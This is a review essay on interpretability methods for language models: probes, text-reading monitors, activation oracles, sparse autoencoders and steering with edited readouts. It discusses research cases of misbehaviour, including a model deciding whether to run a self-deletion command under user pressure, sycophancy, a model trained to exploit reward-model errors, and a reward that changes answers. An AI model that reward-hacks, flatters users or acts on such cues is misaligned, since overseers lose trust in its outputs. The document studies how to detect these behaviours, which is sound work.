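*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of probes with methods that only read text. It uses nine tasks built from the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B and, in one case, the replies of Gemma 3 27B. Three tasks involve predicting what the model will do next, such as whether it will soon stop reasoning. Two involve detecting whether a user's opinion or an expert's hint influenced an answer, and two involve judging whether an answer or the length of a reasoning trace is unusual for that prompt. The other two are estimating the model's uncertainty partway through a trace and choosing which sentences to keep in a summary.

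Wherever possible, they based labels on many runs. For the task about when reasoning stops, they continued each partial trace 50 times. They labelled a trace "yes" if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 continuations, and "no" if it went on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded traces that met neither condition, so the test contains no cases where the model might have either stopped soon or kept going.

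They compared three kinds of probe with GPT-5.2, which read the trace as a monitor, and with a classifier that used only word frequencies in the trace. They tested every method on material similar to its training data and in an unfamiliar domain. On most tasks, the score is the share of positive cases a method identifies times the share of negative cases it identifies. Guessing scores 0.25, always answering "yes" scores 0, and getting 90% of each kind right scores 0.81.

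On the stopping task, all the probes had an AUC above 0.90 on mathematical problems, even after training on other subjects. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, partly because it predicted in at least 93% of cases that the model was about to stop, when this was true in half of them. The test set had only 58 partial traces, but the difference between the probes and GPT-5.2 is large.

The word-frequency classifier had only the text, but it also did much better than GPT-5.2, as the probes did. The words must therefore have contained a signal that GPT-5.2 failed to use, so the probes' advantage over GPT-5.2 doesn't show that the activations contained something the text did not. Like the probes, the classifier had learned from about 46,000 examples, while GPT-5.2 had at most a handful. So a fair text-only baseline for a probe needs the same training as the probe.

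Another task shows how a cutoff can exaggerate a difference. A user repeatedly told Gemma that its answers were wrong, and the prompt gave Gemma a command that would supposedly delete the model. The methods had to predict whether Gemma would use the command in its next reply. Two of the three kinds of probe scored much higher than the methods that used text. But the probes had similar AUCs to GPT-5.2's confidence ratings, so much of the difference came from the cutoffs.

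The sycophancy task shows how a probe can be trained on faulty labels. The researchers asked the model about each moral dispute 50 times with the user's opinion and 50 times without it. They labelled a run sycophantic if it gave the user's preferred answer and the opinion had raised that answer's frequency from below 15% by more than 30 percentage points. Suppose the frequency rises from 14% to 45%. About 14 of every 45 runs with that answer would probably have given it anyway, so nearly a third of the sycophantic labels would be wrong. Ivanova and colleagues adjust the scores for this, but a probe trained on these labels still learns from the wrong ones.

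On moral disputes like those in training, linear probes scored 0.81 and the best GPT-5.2 monitor scored 0.83. When the task was to judge whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, both fell to about chance, though their AUCs held up better. The model also tended to be less certain of its answer in the sycophantic runs. A baseline that used only this uncertainty reached an AUC of 0.83 on the sarcasm task, competitive with the best methods. So a successful sycophancy probe may only detect that the model is undecided, as the probe in Sood's test of social proof may have done.

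To measure uncertainty, Ivanova and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence, added "So, the answer is:" and recorded the probability *p* of each option. They then calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

H is 0 if the model gives one option all the probability and 1.39 if four options are equally likely. Like Zhang and colleagues' δ, H measures how strongly the model favours an option, but it also depends on the wording of the interruption. With five different phrases, the average rank correlation between the results was 0.62, so some of a method's apparent errors may come from the choice of phrase.

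The table compares three methods on this task and on one where the prompt cites a Stanford professor's answer and the method has to tell whether the model deferred to it. The entropy scores are R², where 0 is no better than always predicting the average and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Professor's hint, familiar | Professor's hint, new domain | Entropy, familiar | Entropy, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
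| Attention probe, all tokens | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| Word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 | below 0 |
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −1.64 |

GPT-5.2 detected the professor's influence best on familiar questions, while the attention probe did best in the new domain. That domain had only 20 questions, so the ranking could easily change with different questions.

The negative R² scores for entropy may make the probes look worse than they are. The average entropy was about 0.03 on one of the new datasets and 0.45 on another, so a probe could get the scale wrong and still rank the cases well. For example, if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and every prediction is 0.2 too high, R² is 1 − 0.04/0.01, or −3, even though the ranking is perfect.

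Auditors lack labelled examples of the behaviour they suspect, so they would usually apply a probe to cases unlike its training data. These results suggest that when the probe and the readout disagree on such cases, the probe will often be wrong. Before giving a disagreement much weight, researchers should check the probe on at least some labelled cases from the new domain.

### Oracles trained on the same tasks

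Ivanova and colleagues did not test an activation oracle, but Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on the tasks Ivanova and colleagues used. They report that these narrowly trained oracles quite consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. They call this a very consistent observation but don't give scores for each task.

One explanation is that a linear probe already extracts nearly everything about these labels that the activations contain. Another is that both methods are limited by errors in the labels they both learn from. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way, an oracle's ability to write sentences gave it no advantage on a narrow question.

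Methods with similar scores can also disagree on individual cases. If two methods are each right 90% of the time, they could agree on anything from 80% to 100% of cases. Combining an oracle with a probe would help if they made different mistakes, since the oracle's agreement would add almost nothing if they made the same ones. Researchers would have to publish each method's answers on individual cases to show which is true.

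An oracle trained this way is much like a probe. When it answers "yes" to whether the user influenced the model, it may be using the same correlate as the probe, such as uncertainty. A general oracle that has never seen the labels would be a more independent check, but probably a less accurate one. Bauer and colleagues advise aiming to match the performance of probes. Using a probe as a standard for the oracle to reach seems better than treating the probe's agreement as confirmation.

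### Words that an oracle fails to name

A verbalizer can fail to meet this standard even when the information is clearly present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested this with 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to keep one of five words secret. The researchers trained separate oracles on activations from the original model and from the fine-tuned ones, then asked each oracle for the secret word.

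The results are clearest for models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" model tended to do the reverse.

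The researchers then trained probes on the oracles' own activations, near the last layer. When the target was giving a hint, the probes identified which of the five words was secret 93% of the time in the "leaf" oracle and 94% of the time in the ordinary oracle, compared with 20% by chance. Yet when the researchers converted the activations at that layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, "leaf" typically ranked 8,788th in the "leaf" oracle and third in the ordinary one. The "leaf" oracle apparently had the information but didn't turn it into the right word.

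The probes are less conclusive than these percentages suggest. Probes on the target models' activations were at least 98% accurate even when the model was answering an unrelated question, such as a multiplication. Activations from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and test data, so the paper warns that the probes may have identified the model instead of its word. Probes trained on one version of the fine-tuning also worked on others, which makes that explanation less likely. The same doubt seems to apply to the probes inside the oracles, where there were only two target models for each word.

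However, the omission doesn't depend on the probes. The ordinary oracle could usually name the word from activations of the same target models, so those activations contained the information in a form that an oracle could use. The oracle that omitted the word may have learned to ignore traces of it because they were present in nearly all of its training activations, whatever the correct answer was.

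Verbalizers should also be able to miss information in the activations of natural states, but the percentages may not carry over, because the states in this experiment were planted and it used only one base model and five words. For a natural state, researchers would have no reliable labels to train a probe. They could still train several oracles on activations from different models and check whether one reports what another leaves out, as the ordinary oracle did here.

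### Support from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem of labels taken from behaviour because researchers train them without labels. The researchers then work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such features supported the claims in their NLA readouts and generally found strong agreement. They add that this agreement is hard to measure precisely because the readouts' claims are often more specific than the features. This limits what the agreement can establish, since a feature for Korean history would also fit the readout that named the wrong Korean chronicle.

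The two methods may also share errors. Both learn to reconstruct the same kind of activation, and a topic that is obvious from the text will show up in both. So their agreement is decent evidence that the activation represents a theme, but weak evidence for a claim about a plan or motive.

A claim can also be correct when no feature supports it. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Fraser-Taliente's team trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text, using the same layer. The autoencoder had features for individual habits such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The NLA did mention known reward-model biases.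 An auditor who rejected every claim without a matching feature would have discarded the correct explanation.

The NLA's readouts may have drawn on information about these biases in its own weights, but they probably also depended on the activations. Readouts from NLAs trained at a later layer included particular biases but not the reward model. If the idea had come only from the weights, the choice of layer should have mattered less. Earlier work on this model had also found features for reward-model bias near the middle of the network but not at later layers.

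### Probing for the path not taken

You can't tell from a model's answer whether it considered the alternatives. In a single-author preprint, Sion tried to find out with a probe. Each prompt described a small network of states and asked Gemma-4-31B to choose action A or B, which led to separate branches. The probe used the activation just before the answer to identify the second state on the branch the model did not choose. The labels came from the network in the prompt, so they didn't depend on the model's behaviour.

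Sion sets five requirements for claiming that a model represents such a future state:

- The researchers must define the target clearly.
- They must take the activation before the output, at a stated position.
- The signal must change when the alternative changes.
- They must rule out that the probe reconstructed the answer from the prompt, the model's choice or the candidate labels.
- They must show that the probe works, using positive controls, new examples and enough data.

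Meeting all five would support only the claim that the activation contains information about the alternative. It would not show that the model had simulated that path or used the information to choose.

For the main test, Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and opened the sealed test data only once. The probe had to pick the right state from six candidates in both networks of a related pair. Random guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time. The probe succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded in 19.5%. Even a probe that did three times as well as guessing would have been far less accurate than this baseline.

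This failure is weak evidence about the model because the probe itself worked poorly. It scored each candidate by combining the activation with a vector for the candidate's label. These vectors were the same in every context, and with them the probe could not reliably identify even states named in the prompt. Sion then switched to vectors recorded where the model read each label. With these, the probe identified the unchosen state in both networks of a pair up to 69% of the time on development data.

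But these new vectors already contained information about the network, so the success might not have come from the activation before the answer. A probe could also succeed without any information specific to the unchosen path, because only two states were possible at that depth, one on each branch. A control that identified the chosen state and then picked the other was right in 82% of pairs.

Verbalizers face the same problem with two-option questions. If a model answers A, an auditor already knows that it would otherwise have answered B. A readout of B as the alternative is informative only if it also shows that the model was close to choosing B.

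To separate the two sources of information, Sion built pairs of networks in which the model's choice and the vectors for the two candidates were identical. The networks in each pair differed only in which of two continuations on the unchosen branch led to a reward. A method that used only the choice and the candidate vectors would have to give the same answer for both networks, so it could be right at most half the time. To do better, a method would have to use the activation before the answer.

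The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance (p = 0.18). This time it had passed its positive controls. It identified a state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time and that branch's continuation 75.6% of the time. When the order of the prompt allowed the candidate vectors to differ, its accuracy on the unchosen branch rose to 70.3%. Sion treats all these follow-up results as exploratory.

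These results don't show that Gemma ignores the path it rejects. Accuracy on the first positive control rose from 39% to 75% as the number of training examples grew from about 218 to 852, so a probe trained on more data might detect a weaker signal. The study also used a single model and an artificial task.

Before collecting the data, Sion also replaced a scoring rule that wrongly treated guesses about paired networks as independent. The rule counted a success when both answers were right, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. But the correct answer always switched between the two networks, so a simulated guesser that also always switched its answer was right about both half the time. Under the original rule, this guesser wrongly passed in every simulation.

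Researchers could give an activation oracle the same pairs. They would ask the same question each time, listing both candidates, so that only the activation could change the oracle's answer. The oracle could still succeed by text inversion if it recovered the changed rule.

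## Does altering the state and watching the behaviour settle the matter?

A later answer or a probe can agree with a readout for reasons unrelated to the state the readout describes. Researchers can reduce that risk by changing the state and checking whether the behaviour changes as the description implies. Šekrst and Geld use an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 as their standard. The model had to name the capital of the US state containing Dallas, and it seemed to arrive at "Texas" before it answered "Austin". When researchers suppressed the feature for Texas and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

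That experiment took a lot of work, because the researchers first had to find the feature. A similar test takes much less work with an NLA, because its reconstructor already turns text into activations. A researcher can edit the readout and use the reconstructor to compute the corresponding change in the activations.

### From an edited sentence to a vector

The researcher rewrites the claim to be tested and leaves the rest of the readout alone. The reconstructor, AR, then converts both versions into activations, and the difference between them is the edit direction:

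Δ = AR(edited readout) − AR(original readout)

The target model runs on the same prompt again, and the researcher's code adds this direction to the activation h at one token:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Dividing Δ by its length leaves only its direction, and α sets how long the added vector is relative to the activation. When α is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

The subtraction removes much of what the two reconstructions share, including many of the reconstructor's errors. It also removes most of the effect of every claim the researcher left unchanged. The readout for the carrot couplet, for example, quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Both versions contained the phrase, so it contributed little to Δ, and the test could succeed or fail regardless of whether it was true.

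The scaling hides how much the edit changed the reconstruction. If the two reconstructions differ by only 5% of the activation's length, for example, steering with α at 0.5 makes that difference ten times larger. An edit that barely changes the reconstruction can therefore yield a vector strong enough to change behaviour, so researchers should report the original length of Δ along with the result.

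### From a rabbit to a mouse

In the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the readout from the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. They then added the resulting vector at the line break only.

At strengths of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers. One clean success was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some completions degenerated, including one that ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat" and another that added a note in brackets saying the context was meant to be slightly humorous.

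An arbitrary disturbance would hardly ever produce "mouse", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The effect also lasted over several words, since the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious" before the new ending. But both of the new endings were in the edited text, so the vector may simply have made those words more likely without changing the model's plan for the line. The lack of a rhyme fits this explanation, because a model with a working plan for a couplet would presumably have found a word that rhymed.

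The researchers also tried replacing the activation at the line break, instead of adding to it, with the reconstruction of the edited readout, scaled to the same length. This did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour, but it consistently led Haiku 3.5 to produce "mouse", provided the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the model's planning.

For Haiku 3.5, the replacement is good evidence that the activation at that layer and token helps determine the rhyme. The replacement may have failed on Opus 4.6 because the plan matters most at another layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate. Replacement inserts the edit at its natural size, whereas steering can enlarge it. The steering result therefore shows that a strong push at the line break can change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but the activation there may contribute little without intervention.

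### From a reward to a penalty

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed another experiment in which the edited text does not name the new behaviour. They returned to the case in which a promised reward led Opus 4.6 to give even numbers when the user had asked for an odd one. Without the system prompt, which described the reward in a line of code, the model always gave an odd number.

The reward appeared most clearly in the readouts at the closing bracket of the tag around the code. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these readouts, so "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They averaged the vectors from five readouts of the same token, added the average at that token only, and sampled an answer. They repeated this ten times with new readouts.

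The model now gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than when the researchers added a random vector. It still answered with a number every time, so the steering had not simply made it incoherent. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so merely promoting the words in the text would not explain the change. The experiment is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the model had to combine the altered information with the request to get from a penalty on even numbers to an odd answer.

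It has a weakness that the rhyme lacks, though. The answer could only be odd or even, and the user had asked for odd, so anything that stopped the model from using the reward information would probably have restored the odd answers, whether or not the model now represented a penalty. An edit from "rewarded" to a neutral word such as "mentioned" would be a better control than a random vector, which has no particular connection to rewards. Researchers could also have the user ask for any number. The model should then return to its usual mix of odd and even numbers if it has only lost the reward information, but give more odd numbers than usual if it represents a penalty.

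The behaviour was also fragile before any steering. Small details of the prompt and numerical differences in the computation changed whether Opus 4.6 gave odd or even numbers, and a larger reward in the code made even answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment depends on particular sampling settings and does not appear to replicate on the public interface. A model this close to switching may need only slight steering to change its answers, so a good control matters more. Outside researchers cannot run the steering test themselves because the weights of Opus 4.6 are not public.

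The researchers conclude that the readout captures the model's latent belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds much as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. The weaker reading seems right, because steering would have the same effect in all three cases.

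### Vectors from the wrong problem

The informal test of NLAs on competition mathematics included a control that the Opus experiments lacked. It began with the problem about composite numbers that Gemma answered with 561, apparently because it was looking for a Carmichael number. The researchers replaced the phrases in the readout that pointed to a Carmichael number with ones about powers of two with composite neighbours, then steered Gemma with the difference. Its answer changed from 561 to 6, which is correct.

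This is weaker evidence than it looks on its own. The mistake appeared in the readout, and removing it from the text also removed it from the answer. But when the researchers steered the same problem with vectors built from edits to other problems, which had nothing to do with Carmichael numbers, about 17% of those vectors also led Gemma to the correct answer.

The researchers then compared the two kinds of vector on 65 problems that Gemma had got wrong and that seemed likely to respond to steering. Some had readouts that hinted at a mistake, while others mentioned a clearly irrelevant idea that was easy to edit out, such as the golden ratio. These are the numbers of problems that each kind of vector corrected:

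| Vector added | Problems corrected |
|---|---|
| From an edit to the same problem's readout | 11 of 65 (17%) |
| From an edit to another problem's readout | 10 of 65 (15%) |

A vector from another problem is a much closer match to the real edit than a random vector is, because it also comes from subtracting two reconstructions of similar text and so points in the kind of direction that the reconstructor produces. It differs mainly in content. If it works as well as the real edit, the success doesn't depend on what the edited text says about this problem. Here the vectors were not similar to one another, so they did not share a general "correct the mistake" direction. The researchers suggest that almost any disturbance was often enough to make Gemma give the right answer, perhaps because that answer was already a close second.

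With only 65 problems, the true difference could plausibly be more than ten percentage points in either direction, so the comparison can't rule out a real advantage for the matching edits. The researchers also chose the problems ad hoc, and not all of the readouts explained the specific wrong answer. Still, the result removes most of the evidential value of the single success with 561. Without the vectors from other problems, it would have been easy to present that case as proof that the NLA had found Gemma's error.

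Neither Opus experiment included this control. The omission matters more for the reward, where half of all whole numbers count as a success, than for the rhyme, where a vector from an unrelated edit would be unlikely to produce "mouse".

### Opposite edits at the same place

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares edits with opposite meanings. Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, and applied it at paragraph breaks in 200 correct solutions. The last passage of each readout predicts what comes next. One edit replaced that passage with a prediction that the model would double-check its work, beginning with "Wait", and the other with a prediction that it would continue the derivation.

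Vitenko added each vector once, with α at 0.25, and let the model write 60 more tokens. These are the shares of continuations whose next paragraph opened with an expression of doubt:

| Vector added | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" | Before an ordinary paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 8.8% |
| Random vector | 94.1% | 6.5% |
| Doubt edit | 96.7% | 35.1% |
| Continue edit | 74.2% | 6.5% |

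Each edit serves as a control for the other, since both have the same source and strength. The doubt edit made doubt four times as common before ordinary paragraphs, while the continue edit had no more effect than a random vector. Before "Wait", only the continue edit had a substantial effect. The direction of the change therefore depended on the content of the edited text, which the mathematics test did not show.

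The low strength was essential because at larger strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the comparison could no longer show whether the meaning of the text mattered. Other steering tests need the same precaution, since a researcher who raises α until the behaviour changes may raise it so far that the controls no longer differ from the real edit. These edits also share the rhyme's weakness, because the doubt edit contains the word "Wait", which is one of the expressions that counted as doubt.

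Vitenko also averaged the continue edits from 35 places in one solution into a single direction. While the model solved other problems, Vitenko added this direction at paragraph breaks after the first 255 tokens. On the full GSM8K test set of school mathematics problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. In separate tests on an easier part of GSM8K and on a harder set of problems, random vectors of the same strength left the average length unchanged or increased it. So a direction built from edited readouts can have a large and fairly specific effect on problems other than the one it came from.

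### What a successful edit leaves open

With suitable controls, a successful edit shows that the direction built from the text affects the behaviour in the way the text suggests, but not that the original readout was true. The reconstructor has learned to turn text into activations whether or not the text is true. Suppose a verbalizer wrongly reports that a model is planning to write "rabbit". A researcher could still change the word to "mouse" in the report, obtain a vector that represents a mouse instead of a rabbit, and steer the model to write about a mouse. The test would succeed because of the reconstructor, and the researcher would not notice the verbalizer's mistake.

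Researchers could test whether the readout contributed anything by writing a plausible description by hand, without looking at the activation, and making the same edit to it. If this steered the model equally well, the verbalizer's reading would have added nothing to the result. Vitenko names this as an untested limitation, and some of the preprint's other results suggest that it is a serious one. Directions built from different solutions and different places in them were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. When Vitenko reworded the replacement sentence in five ways, the average similarity fell to 0.754. The direction apparently depended more on the wording of the edit than on which readouts Vitenko edited, although averaging over many places would also smooth out differences between the readouts.

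A successful edit also doesn't show that the readout was completely accurate. At one of the 35 places, the readout correctly described a contradiction in the solution but quoted a sentence that the model had never written. Success also doesn't show much about which part of an edit mattered. In the rhyme experiment, the researchers changed three words at once, and "house" may have come from the change to "habit" as much as from any new plan about a mouse.

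The described state may also not be what usually causes the behaviour. Adding a strong vector can produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, much as a handbrake can stop a car that drivers normally stop with the pedal. In work on steering for evaluation awareness, a direction that changed a model's behaviour did not predict that behaviour when the model wasn't steered. To get evidence about the usual cause, researchers have to remove or replace the state that is already there, as they did by suppressing the model's representation of Texas in the Dallas experiment and by direct replacement on Haiku 3.5.

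Šekrst and Geld suggest using edits to check readouts one clause at a time. They distinguish clauses that identify a state from clauses that describe what it does. In their example, a readout describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor, so the second could be false without lowering the score. They propose editing only the second part. If the reconstruction stays the same, the clause counts as unverified. If it changes, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks the clause against the model's behaviour.

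This is a sensible way to screen claims, and it would expose explanations that don't affect the reconstructor's output. It works only if the researcher looks at Δ before scaling it. The steering stage still has the false rabbit problem, because changing "soften" to "exaggerate" could make a model exaggerate bad news even if the original state had nothing to do with softening it. A hand-written readout with the same clause would again be a useful control.

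### When an edit fails

A failed edit is weak evidence against a readout because many other things can cause it. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, token or strength, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere. The reconstructor may also translate the edit badly. Vitenko's NLA had an FVE of 0.63 on web and chat text but only 0.30 on activations from written reasoning, which the experiment used.

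How a model splits its answer into tokens can also limit what an edit achieves. Gemma answered 4 to a problem whose correct answer was 12, and its readout suggested a plausible misreading of the expression. Editing the readout changed the first token that Gemma favoured, but the full answer was still wrong. On Llama, steering the ten most promising cases sometimes changed the answer but never corrected it. The researchers point out that Llama seems to write up to three digits in one token, whereas Gemma writes one digit at a time, so steering that gives Gemma the right first digit may not be enough for Llama.

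In a hypothetical example, editing a true readout changes the behaviour as expected 50% of the time, and editing a false one does so 15% of the time. If the readout is equally likely to be true or false before the edit, a success raises the probability that it is true to 77%, and a failure lowers it only to 37%. If the reconstructor makes edits to false readouts work as often as edits to true ones, neither result changes the probability.

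Vitenko averaged the doubt edits from the same 35 places. At the strength used for the single edits, the resulting direction did not detectably change how often the model expressed doubt over whole solutions. Reversing the continue direction at the same strength nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs, from 28.7 to 53.2 per solution. The first test alone could therefore mislead someone into concluding that the readouts' references to doubt were unrelated to the model's doubting, or that the model could not be steered towards doubt from those places.

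The doubt edit probably failed because all 35 places came just before the model expressed doubt. The model's activations, and the readouts, may already have contained most of what the edit was meant to add, leaving little to change. The doubt edit did change the reconstruction less than the continue edit did, and the scaling then stretched that smaller change to full strength. The same kind of edit had worked when applied before ordinary paragraphs, where the model was not about to doubt anything. An edit that pushes the model toward what it is already going to do can therefore fail because the original readout was right.
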